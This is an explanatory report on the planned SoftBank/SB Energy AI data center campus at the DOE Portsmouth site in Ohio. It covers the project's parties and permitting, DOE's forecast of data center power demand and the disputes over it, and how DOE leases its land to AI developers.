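# AI data centers on US Department of Energy land: the case of Portsmouth, Ohio

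## What is planned at Portsmouth, and who is involved?

On 20 March 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Commerce announced plans for a 10-gigawatt artificial intelligence (AI) data center at a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, a village in southern Ohio. They announced it with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group; SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the project; and AEP Ohio, the electric utility that would build the power lines. SB Energy would also build about 10 gigawatts of new power generation, including 9.2 gigawatts fueled by natural gas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

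Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum travelled to Piketon, where officials and executives broke ground, Newsday (2026) reported. Tim Walsh, who heads DOE's cleanup office, told the crowd that the old works, known locally as the A Plant, would soon be the "AI Plant". The first phase takes up 189 acres of the federal land, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

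Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, said the project would invest $500 billion in this one campus, a scale with little precedent according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank's Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026). DOE gave costs for only two parts of the project, totaling $37.5 billion: $33.3 billion of Japanese money for the gas plants and $4.2 billion for power lines. The rest of Son's figure would have to go toward the buildings and the computers inside them, for which DOE's announcement gave no budget.

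DOE introduced the development as the PORTS Technology Campus. By August, its developer was calling it the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, and the plans had expanded to include neighboring private land. At full size, it would have up to 17 data center buildings, according to draft terms published by Pike County (2026) in November.

### Data centers and gigawatts

A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the equipment to power, connect and cool them. In an AI data center, most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. AI companies need these data centers to train models and to run them. Training creates a model by processing an enormous body of text and other data and adjusting billions of the model's internal numbers, which can take tens of thousands of chips weeks or months. Running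 the finished model takes far less computation per request, but millions of people send requests day and night. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT and the campus's future tenant, says it wants the capacity for both.

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter, estimated that 4,096 GPUs at another Ohio project would draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly 2.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and all other uses. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt campus would hold about four million chips. That project uses a different manufacturer's chips from those planned at Piketon, so this is only a rough guide.

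A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). Ten gigawatts could power seven million homes, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. That is more homes than Ohio has.

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which something uses or produces electricity at a given moment. Energy is the total over time, measured in kilowatt-hours on household bills and in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in statistics for whole countries or industries. A campus that drew 10 GW around the clock would use 10 GW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 gigawatt-hours in a year, or 87.6 terawatt-hours. The real figure would be lower because demand varies. Grid operators focus mostly on gigawatts because they must have enough power plants and lines for the busiest hour of the year. The amount of gas the plants burn depends on the terawatt-hours.

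The campus is described as both 10 GW and 8 GW, but the two figures refer to the same plan. The 10 GW figure covers all the power for the campus, while the 8 GW figure covers only IT capacity, which developers write as GW-IT or IT-GW. Cleanview, a service that tracks data center projects, defines IT capacity as the electricity that reaches the servers and chips. SB Energy (2026) stated that at least 10 GW of new generation "results in" 8 GW-IT, so about a fifth of the power would go to cooling and other equipment.

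OpenAI agreed in August to take about 8 GW-IT. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, wrote that the company would lease most of the campus, but by SB Energy's calculation, 8 GW-IT is all the computing capacity in the plan.

### The site and its owner

Much of DOE's land came from the nuclear weapons programme. During the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, built large plants to make material for bombs. When Congress created DOE in 1977, it inherited those plants, along with the national laboratories. Many of the plants later stopped production, leaving behind contaminated buildings, soil and groundwater. DOE set up its Office of Environmental Management in 1989 to clean up the contamination, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Cleanup Progress*. DOE still owns large industrial tracts that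 it no longer needs for their original purpose. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its sites, including Portsmouth, as places where AI companies might build.

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant is named after a city farther south. The Atomic Energy Commission chose the site beside the Scioto River in August 1952 for the last of three American gaseous diffusion plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE). Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. To raise that share, workers pumped uranium in gas form repeatedly through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often. The first units started in 1954, and the whole plant was running by March 1956. It first enriched uranium for weapons, then shifted towards fuel for power stations from the 1960s. In that later period,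 a sister plant in Paducah, Kentucky, enriched uranium up to 2.75% and shipped it to Portsmouth, which enriched it to between 4% and 5%, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cleanup began in 1989, while the plant was still operating, under a consent decree between DOE and the state of Ohio. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) took over operations in 1993, ended enrichment in May 2001 and returned the plant to DOE in 2011 for decommissioning, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background*. The plant occupies about 1,200 of the reservation's 3,777 acres. By January 2026, demolition had begun on the second of its three huge enrichment buildings, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reported.

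### The parties

DOE is leasing part of the site to an affiliate of SB Energy, which has promised as part of the deal to pay for faster cleanup, according to DOE's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026). The Commerce Department is involved through trade policy. The $33.3 billion for the Ohio gas plants is part of the $550 billion that Japan has committed to invest in the United States under an agreement with the Trump administration.

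SB Energy, the developer, would build, own and operate the data centers. Founded in 2019 and based in Redwood City, California, it employs more than 250 people. In its notice to federal permitting officials, SB Energy counted 13 power projects, finished or under construction, totaling 5.8 GW. The generation planned for this one campus is nearly twice that. SiliconANGLE reported that the company's data center business brought in practically no revenue in the first half of 2026. SB Energy needs outside money to grow. By May, it had raised more than $1.8 billion from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares Management, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). It has since filed to sell shares to the public.

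AEP Ohio would build the transmission lines, and SB Energy has committed to paying for them. The lines and the gas plants would connect to the regional grid, which is run by PJM, the operator of the region's power market.

OpenAI and NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly joined the project on 17 August 2026. OpenAI will be the customer, under a 20-year lease. It also works with SoftBank and the software company Oracle on Stargate, a programme to build AI data centers across the United States. NVIDIA will be the only supplier of computing hardware, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and will provide credit support for the first 4.25 GW-IT. Because the developer's customer and chip supplier are also its investors, OpenAI's lease is weaker evidence of outside demand for the campus than a lease from an unconnected company would be.

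Several public bodies have a say in what SB Energy may build. Construction on the private land would disturb streams and wetlands, which requires permits from the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA). SB Energy applied to the Corps on 27 May 2026, and *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that it applied to the state at about the same time. In June the project entered FAST-41, a federal programme that publishes a joint permitting timetable for large projects but does not waive any permits. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) lists the Corps as the lead agency. Gas plants need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. Pike County, where the project would be built, is negotiating with SB Energy over tax exemptions and the payments the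 company would make in exchange.

### From announcement to construction

Construction did not start with the March ceremony. According to Cape Fear Advisors, satellite images from 27 October to 10 November showed cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but no foundations. In *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026), a company spokesperson said that grading was beginning on a limited area for which SB Energy already held permits, and that construction of the first 800 MW would begin before the end of the year.

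The county commissioners approved a term sheet on 18 November, but Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that it is not binding and that no money will change hands until the parties sign a definitive agreement. The state siting board will hold a public hearing in December on one of the gas plants, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026). The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) shows two of four federal reviews complete and 29 January 2027 as the estimated completion date for the other two.

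OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the last of the buildout in 2032. It has made development conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

| Date | Event | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | DOE lists Portsmouth among 16 possible sites for AI data centers | Done | Newsday |
| February 2026 | SB Energy unveils a plan for 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation | Announced; plants not built | Bloomberg Law |
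| 20 March 2026 | DOE, the Commerce Department and the companies announce the campus and break ground | Ceremony done | U.S. Department of Energy |
| 27 May 2026 | SB Energy applies to the Army Corps for a permit on private land | Application filed; decision pending | SB Energy |
| 16 June 2026 | The Permitting Council announces FAST-41 coverage | Done | Permitting Council |
| 17 August 2026 | OpenAI announces its agreement for about 8 GW-IT | Agreement made; capacity not built | OpenAI |
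| 28 September 2026 | The Permitting Council's director gives the Army Corps more time | Done | Permitting Dashboard |
| Mid-November 2026 | SB Energy starts grading a limited area | Under way | Forster |
| 18 November 2026 | Pike County commissioners approve a non-binding term sheet | Done; binding agreement only planned | Salley |
| 10 December 2026 | The Ohio Power Siting Board holds a hearing on a gas plant | Planned | Buckeye Country 105.5 |
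| By the end of December 2026 | SB Energy starts construction of the first 800 MW | Planned | Forster |

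## What did DOE warn about AI's demand for power by 2030?

On 7 July 2025, eight months before the ceremony at Piketon, DOE released a study warning that the country could run short of power by 2030. The claim that AI data centers will take half of America's new power comes from the accompanying fact sheet, *The Department Of Energy’s Resource Adequacy Report Affirms The Energy Emergency* (2025). In it, DOE estimated that "an additional 100 GW of new peak hour supply is needed by 2030", with 50 GW of that "directly attributable to data centers".

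DOE prepared its *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) with help from two of its national laboratories. "Resource adequacy" is the industry's term for having enough power plants to meet demand at every hour, even when some plants break down. President Trump ordered the study in April 2025 so that DOE could identify regions at risk of shortage and keep important power plants there from closing.

In September 2025, DOE repeated the study's warning of a hundredfold increase in blackouts when it announced a programme to speed up large grid projects, in *Energy Department Launches Speed to Power Initiative, Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects*. In March 2026, it gave a figure for data centers, but only for PJM, the regional grid that includes Piketon. DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) attributed 15 GW of PJM's 25 GW of expected growth, or 60%, to data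 centers.

### Half of what?

DOE's "half" refers to growth in peak load, the highest demand that a grid must meet at one moment. DOE assumed 50 GW of growth from data centers and 51 GW from all other users, which together make about the 100 GW in the fact sheet. The study's projected peaks differ slightly from this sum, with the national peak rising from 774 GW to 889 GW, or to only 826 GW without data centers. Data centers would then add 63 GW of the 115 GW increase, or 55%, so "about half" is still a fair summary.

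MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, made the claim broader by reporting that AI data centers would consume half of all new American electric power by 2030. Readers could take "new power" to mean new power plants or growth in annual electricity use, and the data centers' share is different for each.

Running at full power all year (8,760 hours), 50 GW of data centers would use 438 terawatt-hours (TWh). American data centers now use 256 TWh a year, about 6% of the national total, according to an industry think tank's figures in E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. That implies a national total of roughly 4,300 TWh, or an average draw of about 490 GW, which is 63% of the 774 GW peak. If the other 51 GW of new demand also averaged 63% of its peak, it would add about 280 TWh a year.

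| What data centers take a share of | New data center demand | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in peak load by 2030 | 50 GW | 101 GW | 50% |
| Growth in yearly consumption by 2030 | 438 TWh | about 720 TWh | about 61% |
| New generating capacity by 2030 | 50 GW | 209 GW | 24% |
| Today's yearly US consumption | 438 TWh | about 4,300 TWh | about 10% |

Most of the 209 GW of new capacity is solar and wind power, which often produces much less than its rated output. The 24% therefore does not mean that the other three-quarters would be left for everyone else.

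In July 2026, President Trump made the far larger claim that the AI industry needs "more energy than the entire country produces right now". PolitiFact rated this Mostly False. In the projections it reviewed, data centers account for 9% to 25% of US electricity demand in various years between 2028 and 2050.

### From demand to blackouts

DOE first chose 50 GW as its figure for data center growth by 2030. Other organisations' projections ranged from about 35 GW to 108 GW. DOE called 50 GW a midpoint, although the middle of that range is about 72 GW. The figure is close to the median of the studies DOE compared. DOE also described it as in line with the central projections of EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, but in DOE's own chart, EPRI's medium scenario is 38 GW and its high scenario is 50 GW.

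DOE then divided the 50 GW among regions, using another forecaster's state-by-state estimates. It assigned 15 GW to PJM and none to New England or New York.

For all other demand, DOE used projections from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid. DOE acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much data center growth those projections already included. DOE may therefore have counted some demand twice.

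DOE assumed that power plants totaling 104 GW would close by 2030, including 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas. It assumed that companies would build 209 GW: 124 GW of solar, 32 GW of wind, 31 GW of four-hour batteries and small amounts of other types, mainly gas. It counted only 22 GW of the new capacity as "firm", meaning it can run around the clock. DOE's summary page for the same study gives lower totals of 154 GW of new capacity and 19 GW of firm capacity.

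DOE fed these assumptions into a computer model that matched supply and demand hour by hour in 23 regions of the country. It ran the model with 12 years of weather data, seven of them partly simulated. Regions that ran low could import spare power from their neighbors. The model set aside a small reserve and counted every hour in which the remaining supply fell short, even slightly.

For today's grid, the model produced 8.1 hours of shortage in an average year. For 2030 it produced 817.7, which is the source of the "100 times" warning. When DOE assumed that no plants would close, the 2030 figure was still 269.9 hours. Growing demand, even after the planned construction, therefore multiplied the hours of shortage by more than 30, and plant closures then roughly tripled them.

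PJM had the worst results. Its average rose from 2.4 hours a year to 430, or to 214 if no plants closed. DOE estimated that PJM would need another 10.5 GW of perfectly reliable capacity even if every existing plant stayed open.

Some demand would go unmet in 818 hours of the year, but the missing energy would come to less than 0.05% of the year's total. DOE's press release, *Department of Energy Releases Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025), warned that blackouts could increase by 100 times. But the study explained that grid operators would not necessarily allow demand to grow that far, and that the shortfall represents "the unrealizable AI and data center load growth" under the study's assumptions. On that reading, the model measures how much new demand the planned grid could not serve. Many data centers would have to wait for a connection or find their own power.

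### The dispute over the assumptions

Critics mostly accepted that demand could grow as fast as DOE assumed. GridLab, a group that analyses power grids, called the growth very aggressive but "not necessarily unreasonable". Caitlin Marquis of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, told Utility Dive that the growth was plausible, though well above some other credible estimates.

The supply assumptions drew much stronger objections. DOE counted closures that owners had announced but not formally begun, yet it counted new plants only if they were far advanced, for example with a signed connection agreement. GridLab argued that this made the future grid look too small, because almost nothing built after 2026 would qualify. It cited June 2025 data from the Energy Information Administration, DOE's statistics agency, which listed 52 GW of closures, half of DOE's figure. The agency also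 listed 35 GW of new gas plants, compared with the 22 GW GridLab found in DOE's study, and 53 GW of batteries, compared with 31 GW.

DOE calculated that, if no plants closed, the country would need 23 GW of perfectly reliable capacity to bring every region up to its standard. The agency's data contain 35 GW more gas and batteries than DOE assumed, so the size of the national shortage depends heavily on which projects DOE chose to count. The extra capacity might not eliminate the shortage, since some plants will close, batteries run down, and new capacity may be in the wrong region.

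GridLab also objected that DOE treated data center demand as fixed. It cited a Duke University study that found the grid could take on about 100 GW of large new users with minimal impact if they were flexible about when they drew power. Data centers that cut their use during the few hours a year when supply is tightest would need far less new capacity than DOE's model implies.

In R Street Institute's *Clean Energy Groups Seek Rehearing on DOE Resource Adequacy Report*, Kent Chandler, a former head of Kentucky's utility regulator, said that most studies of this kind compare several possible futures and rank how likely they are, but that DOE's did not. He told Utility Dive that DOE's assumptions were "near-extreme". Marquis similarly complained to Canary Media that DOE had combined a series of outlier assumptions into a single future.

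Other flaws make the risk look too small. DOE's data on breakdowns leave out failures caused by interrupted fuel supplies. Chandler pointed to the winter storm of December 2022, when fuel problems were among the reasons fossil-fuel plants failed. Such failures matter particularly for a campus that plans to rely on gas. DOE also relied on past weather, although grid officials had urged planners to prepare for worse extremes, according to E&E News' *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid*.

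In August 2025, the American Clean Power Association, Advanced Energy United and ACORE (2025) formally asked DOE to reconsider the study. So did the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), a state agency that represents household electricity customers. The trade groups argued that the study was in effect a rule that DOE would use to force old plants to stay open.

In its *Statement on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), NERC noted "important differences in data and assumptions" but agreed with DOE's main point, that the country urgently needed to maintain enough generation for fast-growing demand.

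DOE responded in March 2026, after consumer advocates and environmental groups challenged an order keeping two old generating units open at Eddystone, Pennsylvania. It restated its results for PJM and added newer evidence. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. The December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in mid-2027, ended 6.6 GW short of what PJM needed to meet its reliability standard. In January 2026, NERC rated PJM at high risk of shortage in 2029 and 2030. This evidence considerably strengthens the warning about PJM because it does not depend on DOE's model, but it gives much less support to the hundredfold figure for the whole country.

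A federal appeals court struck down a DOE order keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, Howland (2026) reported in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*. The judges rejected DOE's broad reading of the word "emergency" in the law it had used. DOE issued the order in May 2025, before it published the study, so the ruling does not settle whether the forecast is right. But the case shows why counting closures can mislead. Campbell's owner had arranged new sources that would more than replace the plant's output, and both the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

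### How newer forecasts compare

Estimates of data center demand have risen since DOE chose its 50 GW figure. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* projects a range for 2030 that is 60% higher than in the earlier EPRI scenarios DOE had drawn on. DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates demand from planned purchases of computing equipment. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) now projects that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030. They use about 4.5% today, according to Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026).

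DOE's assumption fits these estimates fairly well. Adding its 438 TWh of growth to the 166 TWh it assumed data centers used in 2023 gives about 600 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects US electricity demand to grow by about 2% a year through 2030, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). Walton (2026) reported the same rate for 2026 and 2027 from the Energy Information Administration in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*. At that rate, the country would use about 4,750 TWh in 2030, nearly 13% of it in data centers. That share is within the ranges of both EPRI and the Berkeley laboratory, although the calculation assumes that the new data centers run at full power all year.

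Data centers accounted for half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Bove (2026) in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*. The agency expects that share to hold through 2030, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. The IEA's figure is a share of growth in yearly consumption, while DOE's figure, also half, is a share of growth in peak demand.

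Walton (2026) reported in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecasts about 118 GW of data center demand in 2030. That is more than twice DOE's figure for growth, but it includes data centers that already exist.

| Forecast | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DOE, July 2025 | 50 GW added by 2030 | Growth in data centers' power demand |
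| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, June 2026 | 11.8% of US electricity by 2030 (range 9.5% to 15.3%) | Data centers' yearly consumption |
| EPRI, 2026 | 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030 | Data centers' yearly consumption |
| IEA, April 2026, reported by The Deep Dive | About half of US growth through 2030 | Growth in yearly consumption |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026, reported by Walton | About 118 GW in 2030 | Data centers' total power demand |
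| NERC, January 2026, cited by DOE | 4.8% a year in PJM for ten years, up from 2.3% | Growth in yearly consumption by all users |

Converting gigawatts into yearly energy can also exaggerate consumption. The grid supplied about 64 GW to American data centers in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). A constant draw of 64 GW would total about 560 TWh a year, more than twice the 256 TWh in the think tank's count. The two sources may not cover the same facilities, but a gap that wide suggests that data centers use much less energy over a year than a constant draw would require.

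### What the forecast can justify

A 10 GW campus would use at most 87.6 TWh a year, about 2% of current US consumption and a third of what the think tank estimates all American data centers use now. Its 10 GW is a fifth of the data center growth DOE assumed for the whole country and two-thirds of what it assumed for PJM. Only part of the campus would count toward the 2030 forecast, because OpenAI does not expect the last of it until 2032.

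The forecast is a good reason to build power plants and transmission lines in PJM. In DOE's model, the region was short of power even with no plant closures, and PJM's own auction later fell short too. The Ohio project would do little to close that gap because the campus could use about as much power as its planned gas plants produce. But if the plants were ready on time, the campus might not make the shortage much worse.

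DOE's model can't support a case for federal land over private land in the same area, because it treats each of its 23 areas as a single point, with no limits on moving power inside it. A gas plant at Piketon would have the same effect on the results as an identical plant on private land elsewhere in the area. DOE comes closest to an argument about location when it writes that developers can build a data center in 18 months, but that adding the generation to supply it takes more than three times as long. A site where developers could connect new power plants sooner would be valuable, whoever owned the land.

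## How does DOE offer its land to AI companies?

DOE argues that data centers can be built quickly on its land. In April 2025 it listed 16 sites "uniquely positioned for rapid data center construction" (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). DOE normally keeps the land and grants companies a long lease or another right to use it. Before it does so, it usually asks companies for information, chooses sites, invites proposals, selects a developer, negotiates terms and reviews the environmental effects.

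The programme began under President Biden. President Trump kept the idea but dropped most of Biden's conditions.

### The executive orders

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure that required DOE and the Department of Defense each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build "frontier" data centers, which can develop AI models about as advanced as the best of the day. According to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the departments had until 28 February to find the sites, 31 March to invite proposals and 30 June to announce winners. Companies would aim to start construction by 1 January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027.

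The order required companies to secure enough new clean power to match each data center's electricity use hour by hour. Gas plants like those planned at Piketon would have qualified only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Companies also had to pay fair market rent and the costs of environmental reviews and any new power lines. They had to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing their models for national security risks.

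Trump's order of 23 January 2025 dealt with AI policy in general and did not mention federal land. It set a goal of "global AI dominance" and gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan, according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also started a review of measures taken under an older Biden order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked. It left Biden's order of 14 January in force.

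Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025. The White House objected to its "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), has only a short passage on DOE land, with no deadlines and no minimum number of sites. DOE must consult industry, consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive the land, and then offer rights to use the sites it has identified. The order requires the Department of Defense to lease its land competitively, but does not require DOE to do so.

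Most of the July order concerns permits. Agencies must look for exemptions from environmental review, and the Permitting Council may bring large AI projects into FAST-41, a federal programme that sets permitting timetables and that the Piketon campus joined in June 2026. A project can qualify if it needs more than 100 MW of new power or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Projects on private land can get the same benefits, so the order's permitting provisions give DOE's sites little advantage.

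### The request for information

DOE published its request for information (RFI) on 7 April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, and gave companies until 7 May to respond. An RFI cannot lead directly to a contract. DOE stated in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) that responses were not offers, that it would not accept unsolicited proposals, and that it might eventually make all, some or none of the 16 sites available.

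DOE claimed that its sites were secure, had power infrastructure or room to build it, and had research laboratories that companies could work with. It also argued that existing studies of the land could speed up new energy projects. At Idaho National Laboratory, for example, it had already done much of the site study and permitting work for new nuclear reactors.

The sites differed in size, ownership and planned power. DOE owned about 62,000 acres at the Idaho laboratory, while the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado proposed a 100 MW data center on 11 acres. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had 110 acres for a 1,000 MW development that it hoped to open by 2028, later than DOE's target. In Richland, Washington, the land on offer belonged to the city, which had received it from DOE in 2015. Portsmouth's entry described a site designed for 2.2 GW, less than a quarter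 of the power now planned for the campus.

DOE asked ten groups of questions, including which sites companies preferred, how much land and water they needed, what kinds of power plants they would build, and how long a lease they wanted. It asked whether data centers could vary their power use in return for a faster grid connection. GridLab had said DOE's power forecast ignored this kind of flexibility. DOE also asked about sharing computing power with researchers, using DOE data to train AI models, tribal treaty rights, and local worries about noise, water and energy prices.

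DOE said it would not publish a collection of the responses or reveal which companies were interested in which sites, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much demand there was for each site.

The RFI set targets for construction to begin at selected sites by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. These dates were almost identical to Biden's. In *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025), the law firm Perkins Coie also found the RFI largely consistent with Biden's order, except that the RFI did not require clean power.

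### DOE's legal authority and basic terms

In the RFI, DOE cited section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) as authority for its leases. Section 161g allows DOE to sell, lease or otherwise dispose of property acquired for the act's purposes, according to Perkins Coie's *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025). The firm described the second law (which it cited as title 10, not 40) as a power to sell property to states. On that reading, DOE's power to lease land to a private company comes mainly from the Atomic Energy Act. Trump's July order also cited a section of the DOE Organization Act.

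DOE expected to use either a ground lease or an easement. Under a ground lease, the tenant rents the land and puts up its own buildings. An easement is a right to use land for a particular purpose, such as running a power line across it.

Under the terms outlined in the RFI, the developer might have to bear all the costs and liabilities of building and running the data center, and pay for any grid improvements it needed. Contributions other than money might count towards a developer's costs. DOE expected developers to follow state and local electricity rules, including those for connecting to the grid.

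DOE pointed to an earlier programme, Cleanup to Clean Energy, for examples of the terms it might use. Under that programme, it had identified 35,000 acres at five former weapons sites for clean power and held competitions to select solar developers for three of the sites.

### Inviting proposals and choosing a developer

In July 2025 DOE selected four of the 16 sites for initial development, as Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported. Portsmouth was not one of the four. DOE then issued a solicitation, or formal invitation to submit proposals, for each selected site.

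The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for example, offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The land was in two areas, one beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the other at K-25, a former uranium enrichment plant from the Second World War. Each proposal had to include new power generation or a plan to work with a new power project in the region. A data center could start on grid power and add its own supply later.

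DOE required applicants for its Oak Ridge land to be organised in the United States and to have majority American ownership and control. DOE did not write this rule for Portsmouth, where it would appear to exclude SB Energy as long as Japan's SoftBank controls the company.

DOE gave the most weight to what the government would receive and whether the developer could afford the project, followed by the developer's experience. It gave the least weight to the project description and the project plan, even though the plan covered the schedule, permits and grid connection. This order is surprising for a programme meant to save time, because a well-funded company could score highly without having solved its power supply.

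DOE did not have to hold a competition. Federal purchasing rules did not apply because DOE was leasing out land rather than buying a service. It reserved the right to grant use of the property "in any manner it deems appropriate", within the law, and it could reject every proposal.

### Negotiating the lease

After choosing one or more applicants, DOE negotiates the lease. At Oak Ridge, applicants had to propose what they would pay and support the figure with evidence from the local property market. They could offer something other than cash, such as computing power for DOE researchers, if the law allowed it.

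DOE can finance up to 80% of an eligible energy project's cost, but the law restricts loan guarantees for projects that receive other federal support. A lease of federal land is certain to be exempt from this restriction only if the tenant pays full market value in cash. A developer that pays less, or pays in another form, might therefore be unable to get a DOE loan.

The Oak Ridge terms placed almost all the practical work on the tenant:

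- **Land:** The tenant takes the site as it is and pays for any clearing and grading.
- **Power:** The tenant finds its own grid connection. DOE does not have to upgrade its equipment or buy any of the project's electricity or computing.
- **Finance:** The tenant needs DOE's approval to sublet the land, transfer the lease or use it as security for a loan.
- **Ownership:** DOE continues to check for foreign influence throughout the lease and may end it if it finds a serious risk.
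- **Departure:** The tenant removes its buildings and restores the land, with a bond to cover the cost. DOE may instead keep the buildings without paying for them.

DOE expected the same main lease periods at Oak Ridge as Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, described for the Idaho site.

| Step | Timing |
| --- | --- |
| Request for information | 7 April to 7 May 2025 |
| Choice of the first four sites | July 2025 |
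| Oak Ridge solicitation | 30 September to 1 December 2025 |
| Selection and negotiation | No fixed period |
| Development, including design, finance and permits | 6 to 18 months |
| Construction | 1 to 2 years |
| Operation | 10 years or more |

If DOE had signed an Oak Ridge lease the day proposals were due, a data center on this schedule would have opened between June 2027 and June 2029. Only a project near the early end of that range could have met the 2027 target.

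### How environmental review applies to a lease

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions before making them. Leasing land for a data center is a federal decision, so DOE must comply with NEPA. On private land, a project faces a NEPA review only if it needs a federal permit, federal money or another federal decision. Moving a project onto DOE land can therefore add a review it would otherwise avoid.

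DOE first checks whether the project fits a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect and needs no detailed study. If none applies, DOE considers how serious the effects are likely to be. It may prepare an environmental assessment, a shorter study that can end with a finding of no significant impact. If the project would have significant effects, DOE must prepare a full environmental impact statement and then issue a formal record of its decision.

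At Oak Ridge, developers could prepare these documents themselves or pay a contractor that DOE chose and supervised. Either way, DOE remained responsible for the decision.

DOE could sign a lease before completing the review, but only on condition that the review was finished later. If DOE then decided against the project, the lease would end. Until the review was complete, a tenant with a signed lease could usually prepare designs and apply for permits, but could not start construction or disturb the ground.

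Older studies can shorten the process. DOE completed an environmental assessment of the K-25 area in 2011 and found no significant impact from a range of industrial uses. A new project that fits those uses may need little further study. A large power plant might not fit them, in which case DOE would have to study it further.

Trump's July order encourages agencies to use more exclusions. It also presumes that federal financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. That presumption covers loans, grants and similar aid, so it does not exempt a land lease.

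### What federal land changes

Federal land is most attractive for data centers where a site already has much of what they need. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* argued that Portsmouth offered nearby power lines, available water and a landlord willing to speed up permits. A developer could otherwise spend years finding and preparing a comparable site. Dealing with one owner is also simpler than buying land from many.

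Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, recommended in 2025 that the government lease DOE and military land so that developers could avoid state and local zoning. It also proposed a single NEPA study of the effects common to many data centers, for later reviews to build on. Biden had ordered such a study, but Trump's July order relies on exclusions instead.

The Oak Ridge solicitation suggests that these advantages depend heavily on the plot. Local zoning did not apply to the land beside the laboratory, but DOE expected a project at K-25 to follow the city's industrial zoning. Both areas were outside secure fences, and the K-25 land was next to a museum with daily visitors, though some other plots in the RFI were inside guarded laboratory grounds.

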